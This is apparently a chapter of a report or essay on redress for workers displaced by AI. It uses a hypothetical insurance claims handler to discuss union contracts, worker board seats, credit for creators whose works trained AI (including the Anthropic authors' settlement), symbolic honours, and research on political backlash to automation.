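The writers' bargaining position had weakened since 2023 because the industry had shrunk and fewer of them had work. Their health fund was also running out of money. In *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026), the union's eastern branch explains that it accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one to get higher contributions to the fund. The studios will put in a projected $280 million more. The choice is understandable, but it fixes the AI terms until May 2030, by which time AI systems will be very different.

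| Agreement | What workers gave | What workers got | Kind of say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish coal, 2018 | Jobs in 28 mines, sooner than the unions wanted | Early pensions, redundancy pay, retraining, investment in their towns | Bargaining over the terms of closure |
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Rules on gang sizes, loads and repeated handling | A $29 million fund for pay guarantees and early retirement | Bargaining, then little say over new machines |
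| East Coast docks, 2025 | More freedom for ports to use semi-automated cranes | A ban on full automation until 2030, some minimum staffing | Bargaining, with an arbitrator for deadlocks |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 148 days without work | The right to refuse AI tools, and full fees when a studio starts from AI text | Bargaining |
| Hollywood writers, 2026 | A fourth year on the contract, payment for AI training | $280 million for health care, notice of training licences | Bargaining over health care, consultation over training |

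All these workers had something the other side wanted when they negotiated. The West Coast dockers' best decision was probably to start bargaining before machines had taken most of their work. If claims handlers strike after the insurer has installed its AI system, the strike may not delay claims. The insurer needs them most while it is testing the system and someone has to correct its mistakes, so the useful time for a union to negotiate is before that work begins.

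### Seats on the board

Several European countries give employees a legal share of control over companies, which economists call codetermination. Workers may elect some of a company's directors, or a works council, a staff committee that management must inform and consult. Research on the effects of board seats is mostly discouraging, although a director elected by workers like Denise would see the plan before anyone sent an email.

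The best German evidence comes from a change in the law in August 1994. Until then, employees elected a third of the supervisory board even in small stock corporations. The reform ended this for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep it. Researchers compared corporations founded just before and just after the change, using limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to account for general trends. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that employee board seats had an effect on wages close to zero, and rules out an effect above about 4 per cent. By comparison, American union members typically earn 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union workers.

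In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, found that this raised productivity. If it had also made workers like their jobs more, they should have become less likely to quit, but they did not. Other measures of job quality improved slightly at most. Shop-floor representation, which Finland added in 2008, had similarly small effects. Interviews and surveys in an earlier version of the paper suggest that representatives mostly passed information between staff and managers and gained little power for workers.

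Codetermination gives workers a formal say in company decisions. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews studies of it and finds effects on workers and firms that were either zero or small and positive. The paper also examines national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and finds no change in the economy or in the quality of industrial relations. The result on industrial relations matters for redress because people might hope that having a say would make workers more willing to accept decisions that hurt them.

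Defenders of codetermination can reply that these laws give workers very little control. Worker representatives with a third of the seats can be outvoted whenever the other two-thirds agree, and Jäger and colleagues cite weak legal authority as one reason for the small effects. Another reason they give is that countries with such laws already had plenty of informal contact between staff and managers, so a formal seat added little. Companies with no union and no habit of consulting their staff, which include many American employers, might gain more, but this is a guess because the evidence comes from places where these habits already existed.

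The Finnish study found that firms with worker representatives dismissed fewer people during the recession of the early 1990s. Representation may make little difference in an ordinary year but quite a lot when managers are deciding whom to lay off. The second effect matters most to displaced workers, and averages over many ordinary years would hide it.

Recessions end, however, so a firm that expects its orders to return has a good reason to keep trained staff, and representatives can help it find cheaper ways to get through the year. If AI handles Denise's claims for a tenth of the price, her employer won't need her more when the economy recovers. Representatives could still win her a slower timetable, a transfer to another department or a longer test of the system. They could also tell the directors which claims the system gets wrong, which might persuade them to keep more of the staff,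 but only if people in the department know of errors that the managers don't.

### How much say workers ask for

Many Americans in the Elon University survey expected AI to leave workers with little control over their futures, and some workers have asked for more control. Over 1,000 members of the eastern writers' union, which also represents journalists, signed a petition demanding protection from AI and a say in decisions about AI tools at work. Signing takes little effort, and the signers already belonged to a union, so the petition is a poor guide to what Denise's colleagues would want.

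Votes on contracts are a little more informative, because members have to live with the result. In April 2026, writers accepted their new contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90 per cent, according to the Writers Guild of America West's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). Actors accepted theirs in June by a similar margin. But Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted, although their leaders had presented the deal as protection against synthetic performers. Not voting was a reasonable choice, since everyone expected the contract to pass.

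The East Coast dockers complicate the idea that people mainly want to take part. Labor Notes spoke to several who resented the secrecy of the talks and how little the union's leaders had asked of them. They still expected the contract to pass, and it did, almost unanimously. The leaders also had interests of their own, since the union collects 10 per cent of members' container royalties but only 0.9 per cent of their ordinary pay. Workers seem willing to forgive a lot about how a deal was made if it raises their wages by 62 per cent. They might not forgive as much in a deal that ended their jobs, and the Spanish unions took care to hold their meetings before that question arose.

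### When a share brings control

Some proposals would give workers or citizens shares in AI companies, and Americans in the Blue Rose poll liked the idea of owning AI in equal parts. A share can carry both a claim on profits and a vote, and the proposals often don't distinguish the two. Companies can issue shares without votes, and these are just another form of payment, though one that rises if AI does well.

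If a government took a tenth of an AI company worth $1 trillion and divided it equally among 270 million American adults, each would own about $370 of stock. If the company paid out 2 per cent of its value a year, each would receive about $7. Nobody could influence the company with one vote in billions, and few people would read the shareholder papers before voting. A public fund that held the whole tenth could do more, because its managers could question directors and win allies among other shareholders, but the owners of the other 90 per cent could still outvote it. The codetermination studies give reason for caution, because giving workers a third of the board seats did not change much.

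A small stake gives its owner control only if it comes with special rights. Governments that sold off state companies sometimes kept a "golden share", a single share that let them veto certain decisions, such as a takeover. A similar share could let workers' representatives block mass layoffs, or require a negotiation first, however little of the company they owned. The East Coast dockers got their veto from a contract, without owning any shares.

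Ownership can also divide workers. If the staff of Denise's insurer owned the whole company and each had one vote, most of the votes would belong to people outside the claims department, who would gain from closing it. Denise would lose the vote, though she would have heard the argument and her colleagues might decide to be generous to her. Unions face the same conflict, as the West Coast dockers did when they protected registered men and left out everyone who came later.

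Even a stake with full voting rights in the company that made the AI system would give Denise no say over her job, because that company only sold the software. Her employer, the insurer, decided to close the department. To influence that decision, she would have needed a vote at the insurer, or a union contract there, before it signed the order.

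## Credit and honours

Denise had no vote at the insurer, but she has a claim to credit because her files helped to train the system that replaced her. Writers, artists, translators and programmers have the same claim on a far larger scale. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, describe how technology firms trained AI on creators' works, often without consent, and how the resulting cheap content may push the price of creative work below what people can live on. A translator whose forty published novels went into the training data can ask for redress both for losing commissions and for having helped to build the system that took them.

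### What photographers would give up for a name

American law gives most creators no right to be named, whereas France and Italy give authors one that they cannot sign away. Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns (2013), in *What’s a Name Worth?*, tried to find out what credit is worth to the people who want it. (Google paid for some of the research.)

In the first two experiments, photographers each uploaded a nature picture, which an expert would judge against 99 others for a $1,000 prize. Before the judging, they named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of the prize. Some of them, chosen at random, would get only the buyer's money. Others were told that if they sold and the picture won, a major website would also publish it without their name. The rest were told that the website would publish it with their name. Photographers who value credit should ask for less money when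 the deal includes it.

| What a seller gets besides the buyer's money, if the picture wins | Average price, 180 casual photographers | Average price, 77 professionals and serious amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $177 | $440 |
| Publication without a name | $227 | $339 |
| Publication with a name | $132 | $235 |

The professionals and serious amateurs asked 47 per cent less when credited publication came with the deal. They would get it only if they won, and on average they put their chance of winning at about one in two. Sprigman and colleagues therefore divide the saving by that chance:

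value of credited publication = ($440.25 − $234.79) / 0.495 = $415

That figure includes the value of being published at all. The name accounts for $104 of the $205 difference in price, and that part could be due to chance because each group had fewer than thirty people. The dollar amounts are also inflated. A one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $1,000 is worth $10, and every group asked for at least thirteen times as much. The groups can still be usefully compared because they were all about equally overconfident.

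A third experiment tested whether it matters who has the credit to begin with. A designer needed one of five photographs for a contest with a $200 prize. About half of the 420 participants first priced a deal that included credit, then the same deal without it. The other half started with a deal without credit, then priced one with it.

| Starting point | Price with credit | Price without credit | Value of credit |
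|---|---|---|---|
| Credit included | $40.17 | $54.94 | $14.77 |
| No credit | $38.75 | $42.36 | $3.61 |

People who began with credit valued it four times as highly as people who had to buy it. Sprigman and colleagues suspect that the first group saw credit as theirs, and that people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it. They conclude that the United States should be cautious about giving every creator a right to credit, because creators would then overvalue it and fewer deals would go through.

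The result suggests that credit matters more as redress in some occupations than in others. A novelist has had her name on every cover, so an AI system that draws on her books without naming her takes away credit she is used to having. The public never saw Denise's name on a claim file, so on this evidence the missing credit should bother her less, though a $200 photography contest is very different from either woman's career.

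### Credit that brings the next job

A person may want credit because it brings more work, because she enjoys seeing her name, or because she thinks people ought to know who made something. Sprigman and colleagues describe all three motives, but their prices measure only the three combined. The legal scholar Catherine Fisk calls attribution both a psychological and an economic reward.

Credit is worth less to people who are losing their occupation, because part of its value is the work it brings. A translator might take $2,000 less for a novel in return for her name on the title page, with $1,500 of that reflecting the commissions she expects the name to bring. If publishers then give those commissions to AI, her name is worth only $500 to her. Experiments on people with careers ahead of them will therefore overstate the value of credit to someone whose career has ended. Famous names are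 an exception, since a novel sells better with John Grisham's name on it and might sell better still if readers want proof that a person wrote it.

Employers have had their own reasons to credit staff. Fisk writes that when companies began to own what their staff invented, the change seemed to threaten innovation, so firms rewarded it with attribution schemes. An insurer that has closed its claims department no longer has that reason to credit the people who worked there.

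Companies can also use credit to pay people less. The photographers who cut their price by nearly half did so freely, but a company that sets both the fee and the credit line can offer credit in place of part of the fee. This is a good reason for creators to insist on both credit and payment.

### What creators ask for

Campaigners usually ask for consent, credit and compensation, a formula that Monica Boța-Moisin coined in 2017 for the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians adopted the formula in October 2026 for a campaign about the licences that record labels sell to AI companies. The union was about to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records.

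When researchers ask creators about pay, permission and credit separately, credit usually comes last. The biggest survey covered 13,574 members of the UK's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, in Publishers Weekly, reports that authors were not necessarily against AI training on their work as long as they received fair pay (96 per cent), had given permission (91 per cent) and got appropriate credit (87 per cent). The figures are close together because respondents did not have to choose between the conditions.

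Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, found a clearer order of preference in interviews with 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers. All wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary covered it until they left the company. Almost all wanted to be asked first. Only some wanted credit, and those who didn't had sensible reasons. A writer in South Africa said of her readers, "I don't think anyone would know who I am anyway". A software engineer thought the credit belonged to her employer. Others did not want responsibility for what the AI might produce. One designer would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work, and credit would make the connection public.

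Several of the 20 distinguished work for an employer from their own work. They felt detached from the product designs they were paid for, and one said he would be mad if a company trained AI on his personal projects. Most also thought that AI could not yet replace them. One programmer was comfortable with training for the moment but said he would be much more reluctant once the tools could threaten his job. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so any permission he gave then would be a poor guide to what he wants now.

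Academics may care more about credit than most, since citations help them get jobs and promotions. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports on more than 850 academic book authors, most of whom accepted generative AI in principle but strongly favoured consent, attribution and compensation as conditions for using their work. But musicians don't always mention credit. In June 2026, groups of artists and songwriters made three main demands in an open letter, which Complete Music Update (2026) lists as consent, fair pay and clear information about AI deals.

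*Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors at the end of 2024. Seventy-nine per cent would not let anyone train AI on their existing works, even for payment, and 77 per cent said the same of future works. Of the few who would agree for money, half wanted at least $1,000 a work. Participation was voluntary, and angry authors were probably more likely to respond. As in the Jacobs survey, respondents also gave up no money by refusing.

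### What the authors' settlement paid for

A settlement has since given authors a real choice. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, and a federal judge approved the deal in July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, before costs and legal fees. That is four times the usual minimum award for copying a work. Where an author and a publisher both own rights to a book, they divide the payment.

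The settlement money was for a narrower wrong than the one creators complain about in surveys. The authors had a strong case that Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of their books. Fortune says the company used those copies to train Claude, but Anthropic states in the settlement that it trained none of its commercially released models on them. An author who wants payment for helping to train a commercial AI system has therefore not yet received it, even if she has a settlement cheque.

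She has no credit either. Besides money, several authors asked the court for new licensing schemes, the deletion of AI models and attribution in the answers Anthropic's systems give. The judge overruled them because the settlement did not cover such remedies. Anthropic does have to destroy the pirated files, and authors can still sue over what its models write and over anything it did on or after 25 August 2025.

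By April 2026 authors and publishers had claimed the money for 91.3 per cent of the books. Owners validly withdrew only 1,802 books from the deal. Nearly four in five in the Australian survey refused to sell at all, but they were deciding whether to allow training. The people in the settlement were deciding whether to take compensation for copying that had already happened, and turning it down would not have undone the copying. Like Goodin's homeowner, whose house somebody sold without asking, an author can accept the price and still object to the sale. The high rate of claims is good evidence that creators want money, but not that money was all they wanted.

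Denise could not have claimed, because the settlement covered only published books with a registered copyright, and the insurer owns her files.

### Why an AI's answer has no list of authors

The music business depends on knowing who contributed to a song and who is owed money for it. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes how generative AI challenges that system. If a producer samples a drum break, somebody can trace the recording and the drummer, but an AI model keeps no record of where its output came from.

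A language model learns by guessing the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of guesses, the training software slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its next guesses. When training ends, the model consists of those numbers, with no index connecting any of them to a particular book.

In principle, engineers could measure what a book contributed to a model by training the model again without it and comparing the answers. Doing this for half a million books would cost far too much, and each book's measured contribution would nearly always be close to zero. If a hundred textbooks explain compound interest, removing one makes no difference, but removing all of them might leave the model unable to explain it. AFM Local 802 (2026), a branch of the musicians' union, concludes that musicians have bargaining power only as a group, because AI companies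 need millions of recordings.

Naming everyone would be possible and nearly useless. Reading out the books in the Anthropic settlement at two seconds each would take eleven days.

Individual credit is easier to assign in some cases. A system that searches the web before answering can list the pages it used, and a user who asks for a picture in the style of a living illustrator has already named the source. Individual credit makes sense when AI output identifiably reflects a particular person's work, which more than half of the Australian authors thought likely to happen.

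For everything else, credit has to be coarser. One form is a public list of the works in the training data. This is clearly feasible for books, since the settlement needed such a list, which identifies each book by its copyright registration number. It is much harder for forum posts by people who used nicknames. A simpler form is a general statement. One illustrator interviewed by Kyi and colleagues wanted AI companies to admit that they use existing work that may belong to somebody else. Labels that separate human work from AI work were another popular idea, and the Hollywood writers' contract already requires studios to tell writers when material is AI-generated. But labels mainly help people who are still selling their work, and do little for a translator who no longer gets work.

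Denise's case is easier than the novelists'. Her insurer trained its system on its own archive, and it knows which twelve people wrote most of the files. It could say so on its website tomorrow. (She might not thank it. If the system starts underpaying families with burnt kitchens, she will not want her name on it.)

### A star for new Wikipedia editors

Unlike credit, an honour doesn't require anyone to measure a contribution. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether an honour with no money attached can change what people do. New volunteers on the German-language Wikipedia often give up soon after their first edits, so she worked with a group of respected editors to set up an award.

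Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus removed vandals and advertisers from the list of newcomers, which left about 370 people, and drew 150 of them at random to receive an award. The winners found a picture called "Edelweiss with Star" on their discussion page, and the award's official page listed their usernames. Over the eleven months, 1,617 newcomers received the award and 2,390 similar newcomers did not.

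In the following month 42 per cent of the winners were active, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The gap was smaller for editing articles, which 36 per cent of winners did, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Although the award was only a small picture, winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters.

These volunteers used pseudonyms, so the award could not help them get a job. This shows that recognition can matter to people even when it cannot help their careers, which the photography experiments could not show. Gallus suggests that the award made newcomers feel that they belonged, or gave them some standing among other editors.

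This result is hard to apply to someone who has lost her job. The award went to people at the start of something and worked by encouraging them to carry on, which Denise cannot do. Gallus also measured activity, not how people felt, so a displaced worker might enjoy an honour more or less than these figures suggest. The refugee trial did measure well-being, and its certificates of participation did not improve it.

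### When everybody gets a medal

The Wikipedia award also seemed rarer than it was. Winners read that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month, which implies that fewer than 4 per cent won. About 40 per cent of the people who passed the screening won. Nobody received a version of the message that included the 40 per cent figure, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect depended on feeling chosen.

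The value of an honour probably depends to some extent on how few people receive it, because status is partly a matter of rank. Gallus cites laboratory studies in which people gave something up to gain a higher position, and worked harder for a better rank even when nobody else would know of it. If an insurer named one of its twelve claims handlers "claims handler of the decade", she would rise above the other eleven, but giving all twelve the title would not change their ranks relative to one another.

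An honour can also raise the standing of a whole group. A campaign medal goes to everyone who served, and it is still valued because most people did not serve. All twelve handlers could gain standing in their town if the mayor thanked the department for its work after a flood. The gain shrinks as more people receive the honour, and a national medal for everyone displaced by AI might go to millions. It could even harm its holders by marking them as people who had lost their jobs, as food stamps marked the miner's family in Pikeville, so it is safer to honour people for the work they did.

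A selective award has the opposite problem of disappointing the people it leaves out. Gallus could give her first award at random only because the newcomers who missed it were unlikely to know that it existed. She did not randomize the higher awards, because earlier winners who had tried for one and failed might have been discouraged. In a closing department, everyone would know who had received an award.

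Recipients also learn very little from praise that costs the giver little or nothing. Denise's salary is $56,000, so a $40 plaque costs less than two hours of her pay to the insurer, which saves the whole salary every year after she leaves. If the same letter went to all the staff, good and bad, she would learn nothing from it about her own work. The letter would be an insult without severance, but easier to believe after a decent settlement.

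Who gives the honour matters too. The Wikipedia award came from experienced volunteers whose opinion a newcomer had reason to respect. A few lines from the younger handlers who brought her their odd cases would probably mean more to Denise than a speech from the executive who signed the order.

Jacobs thought the status-driven workers in his survey were looking for a better position. Such people may therefore find a tribute to their old job less useful than a title that still involves some work, such as a paid seat on the panel that reviews the claims the AI system gets wrong.

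## Whether redress reduces political backlash

A paid seat on the claims panel might restore some of Denise's standing, but the company or government paying for it may care more about whether she turns against them. Backlash is political action against a change or its sponsors by people who feel harmed by it, such as a protest vote, a strike or a campaign for a ban. Decision-makers have legitimacy when people accept their right to decide, even when those people lose out from the decision.

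A policy can avoid backlash without being legitimate. Denise might take her severance, never complain, and still think the insurer had no right to treat her as it did. Or she might accept that a company may close a department and still vote for a candidate who promises to tax AI. In Marienthal, the unemployed left their political party and stopped borrowing library books, but their calm didn't mean they agreed. Votes and petitions measure backlash, whereas trust in government and satisfaction with democracy come closer to measuring legitimacy.

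### Robots and votes

Earlier automation increased support for radical-right parties, which are nationalist and hostile to immigration. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each voter's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex and education would probably have held in that region before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines can do each job and how fast the country was installing robots. They could not rely on asking people whether a robot had taken their job, because a man who left a factory ten years ago may now drive a van and blame nobody.

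Support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation than among those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where Anelli and his two co-authors worked. Average support was only about 5 per cent, so the gap is roughly the difference between 3 and 7 voters in a hundred. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers found that exposed people felt less able to influence politics. Automation therefore seems to have damaged political legitimacy as well as changing how people voted.

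In the United States, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared the presidential elections of 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. They measured each area's exposure to robots by adding up the following product for all its industries:

share of local jobs in the industry × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide, 2011 to 2015

If car plants provided a tenth of an area's jobs, and car makers had added eight robots per thousand workers, the plants would add 0.8 to the area's exposure, about the average county's total. Each extra unit of exposure was associated with a 2.0-point rise in the Republican share of the two-party vote. That figure fell to 0.5 when the researchers adjusted for education, race, unemployment, factory jobs, Chinese imports and the state. They then recalculated exposure from each area's industries in 1980, which events in the 2010s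 cannot have changed, and the estimated rise was 1.3 points. On that estimate, Donald Trump gained about 0.9 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the presidency, if robot use had hardly risen in those years. This result depends heavily on which estimate is right, because she wins Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With an estimate of 0.5 instead of 1.3, she gains only Michigan and Trump still wins. The election was so close that many things that moved one voter in a hundred could be said to have decided it.

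The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted by MIT News, says that the swing to the Republicans between 2008 and 2016 was stronger where robots had spread most, but that robots had little visible effect on earlier presidential elections. People who lose work to machines may not change how they vote until a candidate speaks to their anger, even if that candidate, like Trump, campaigns against trade deals and immigration rather than robots.

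### Lost income or lost standing

Many of those who turned to the radical right chose parties that did not promise bigger benefits. Their votes are hard to explain by lost income alone, the simplest explanation, because voters who want their income back should favour parties that promise more generous benefits.

Gidron and Hall argue in *The Politics of Social Status* that economic and cultural changes combine to make people anxious about their status, and that this anxiety directly draws them, especially working-class men, to the populist right. A report from Equitable Growth, an American think tank, adds that the far right's core supporters are often people who feel they have something to lose, rather than those who already see themselves at the bottom.

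The political scientist Thomas Kurer, whom Jacobs cites, applies the idea to workers who keep their jobs while their occupation declines. Suppose Denise's insurer keeps her colleague Ray at full pay to approve the letters the AI system writes. Ray used to decide claims, and younger handlers came to him for advice. Now there are no younger handlers, and he approves four hundred letters a day. He has lost no income, so no severance scheme or wage insurance would pay him anything, yet on Kurer's account he might be more likely than Denise to support a populist party. If this is right, redress triggered by a layoff will miss many of the people behind the backlash.

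Some evidence suggests that status anxiety doesn't fully explain the backlash. Anelli and colleagues still found a link between robots and radical-right support after controlling for how threatened people felt in their status and for their views on immigration and tradition. If robots increased this support only by making people anxious about their status, most of the link should have disappeared. But a few survey questions are a poor measure of status anxiety, so the remaining link may still partly reflect it.

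Equitable Growth's *Countering right wing populism* (2025) points out that the economic and cultural causes of right-wing populism are too intertwined to separate cleanly, though their relative weight still matters for policy. Money would probably win back only some voters. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* finds that radical-right voters mostly share a hostility to immigrants but disagree widely about redistribution. A larger unemployment benefit might attract a laid-off welder who votes for a radical-right party but irritate a shopkeeper who does the same.

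Piero Stanig told the psychology news site PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of trade unions partly explains why economic distress turned people to the right. They had not yet tested this idea. The idea would fit the Spanish coal closures, where the unions negotiated the terms and the governing party gained votes.

### Did generous welfare states soften the reaction?

In 2019 the political scientist Jane Gingrich tested whether state support had changed how people exposed to automation voted. According to Jacobs, she found that generous welfare did not appear to reduce the backlash. He uses this result to argue that cash cannot replace the status people lose.

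Evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) seems to contradict this, since American counties that received more of the aid moved somewhat less towards Trump. But the two findings concern different kinds of spending. A country's welfare budget includes pensions, child benefits and much else that people would have received anyway, so a voter whose factory has just automated has no reason to see it as a response to her loss. TAA went to specific workplaces because of what had happened there. Countries also differ in party systems, immigration and history, and a comparison between them cannot allow for all of that.

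Gingrich's result is therefore good evidence that a large welfare state does not by itself protect a government from political backlash over automation, but it is weaker evidence against help aimed at the people who lose their work. Nobody has tested such help in places where machines, rather than imports or a mine closure, removed the jobs. It might be easier to fund there. Italo Colantone, one of Stanig's co-authors, notes in the Bocconi summary that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to be successful and could help pay for redistribution.

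### How different workers react to AI

Jacobs looked for the same politics in attitudes to AI. He asked the workers in his four-country survey whether AI would be good or bad for their country's politics, and whether it would harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry. The table shows how negative each group was about AI's effect on politics, in standard deviations from the average answer. Higher numbers are more negative. The second column of figures adds the estimated effect of expecting one standard deviation more harm to jobs.

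| Profile | Expecting average harm to their industry | Expecting clearly more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-driven | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Purpose-driven | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Community-driven | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Status-driven | −0.18 | 0.30 |

Pay-driven workers are the most negative to begin with. In the British part of the survey they also leaned furthest towards redistribution and were keener than purpose-driven workers to dismantle existing institutions. Negativity rises more steeply in the other three groups when they expect harm to their industry, and Jacobs takes this as support for the idea that people resent losing other things besides pay. But even when they expect a lot of harm, purpose-driven and community-driven workers are only slightly more negative than pay-driven workers, and status-driven workers remain the least negative.

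These are correlations, as Jacobs says. Workers answered both questions from the same list of AI's possible effects, so a pessimistic person would answer both negatively. He replies that general pessimism would affect all four groups alike and cannot explain why some react more strongly. That is a fair answer for this question, but the difference between groups hardly appears elsewhere. People who expected harm to their industry were more likely to call the political system rigged, and on that question pay-driven workers reacted about as strongly as everyone else.

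Workers who expected AI to harm their industry were also no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. Among workers driven by purpose or status, those who expected this harm were less likely to support them. Fear for one's own job had no clear link with voting for these parties, and people who thought AI would probably replace them were less negative about its effect on politics. Perhaps the workers most impressed by AI expect it both to take over their jobs and to do some good.

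AI may produce a different kind of political backlash from the one robots produced, because it threatens office workers. In the British sample, white-collar workers who feared replacement leaned more towards redistribution, while manual and service workers with the same fear did not. If Denise's former colleagues vote for higher taxes on AI companies, that is also backlash, and a government can meet their demand.

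### Speeches and forecasts that changed little

Politicians took a long time to campaign on AI and jobs, even though many people are worried about the issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among the 3,304 people in the control group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. Only 24 per cent knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

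Participants outside the control group each read a short, randomly assigned statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table gives the difference from the control group in percentage points.

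| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic speech persuaded people that somebody should act, but it did not lead more of them to act themselves. It also did little to raise support for any particular form of redress. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by a similar small amount.

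About 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did so on the website. Of those who signed, more than half chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the one for protecting workers and 12 per cent the one for promoting AI. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from making AI a dividing issue, because talking about AI moved people towards the middle.

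That conclusion may already be out of date. The researchers collected their data before most of the layoffs that employers have blamed on AI, and a few paragraphs from an imaginary politician are a poor substitute for a real campaign. The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. The statements also pushed some groups further apart, including people not in work, education or training and people in occupations highly exposed to AI. These people are closest to displacement, so the average participant's calm response is a poor guide to how they would respond.

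Telling people the change is close does not seem to help much either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates hardly changed support for retraining or a basic income. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than the other two.

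People may respond more to seeing a machine do their own work. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers watched a video of an AI system doing the main tasks of their occupation. The video changed their support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent a backlash with cash.

### How much of the opposition is about jobs

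By late 2026 workers were more worried than when Menon and Zhang surveyed them. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Many more people worry about jobs in general. In a June poll for Reuters, most Americans feared that AI would cause job losses (*Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, The American Bazaar, 2026).

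An October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), suggests that people expect AI to bring economic growth but not more jobs. Faster economic growth had a net score of +10 and the creation of more jobs −30, where the net score is the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. Growth was the only one of six items with a positive score. The others included AI's effect on society and support for new data centres.

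Much of the complaint is about who gains. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), based on an Ipsos survey of 1,533 American workers in June, found that 51 per cent thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to owners and executives, while 6 per cent thought workers would get most or all of them. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by cutting jobs and adding pressure. Yet only 10 per cent of those earning under $50,000, and 5 per cent of high earners, thought AI would replace their own job. A scheme that paid only displaced workers would not address most of these people's complaint, although they might like to see a company pay for it.

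In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Voters had many reasons to turn against the president's party, so the national result is very weak evidence about displacement.

The local votes on data centres are closer to the subject, but residents can oppose a data centre for its noise or its effect on electricity bills, whatever they think about jobs. Some may also have been voting against AI itself, because a data centre is the one part of it that a town can refuse. A job guarantee would not reduce the noise or lower electricity bills. Paying the neighbours might not reduce opposition either, since payments to individuals in a German experiment made them less willing to accept power lines.

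### Buying consent

A company selling AI to insurers might find in a poll that wage insurance would cut support for a ban on automated claims by four percentage points, and then campaign for wage insurance. A displaced worker would get the same $8,000 a year as she would from a government that simply wanted to help her, but critics would say that the company was buying her consent.

Their objection matters in practice because if redress is meant to quieten opponents, the money will go to people who can cause trouble. The West Coast dockers got a fund because they could stop the ports, but the trainees whom Denise's insurer never hired have no union and may not know what they lost. A sponsor with this motive also has a reason to stop paying once the anger fades. American unions distrusted TAA because it bought support for trade deals they opposed.

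The reply is that displaced workers are owed fair treatment whatever its effect on votes. On this view, Gingrich's finding would not justify cutting a benefit, nor would the Spanish government's gain of 1.8 points justify having offered one. The size of the payment would depend on how much workers lost, not on the political threat they posed. A sponsor's selfish motive wouldn't make the payment wrong either, because the money would still pay Denise's rent.

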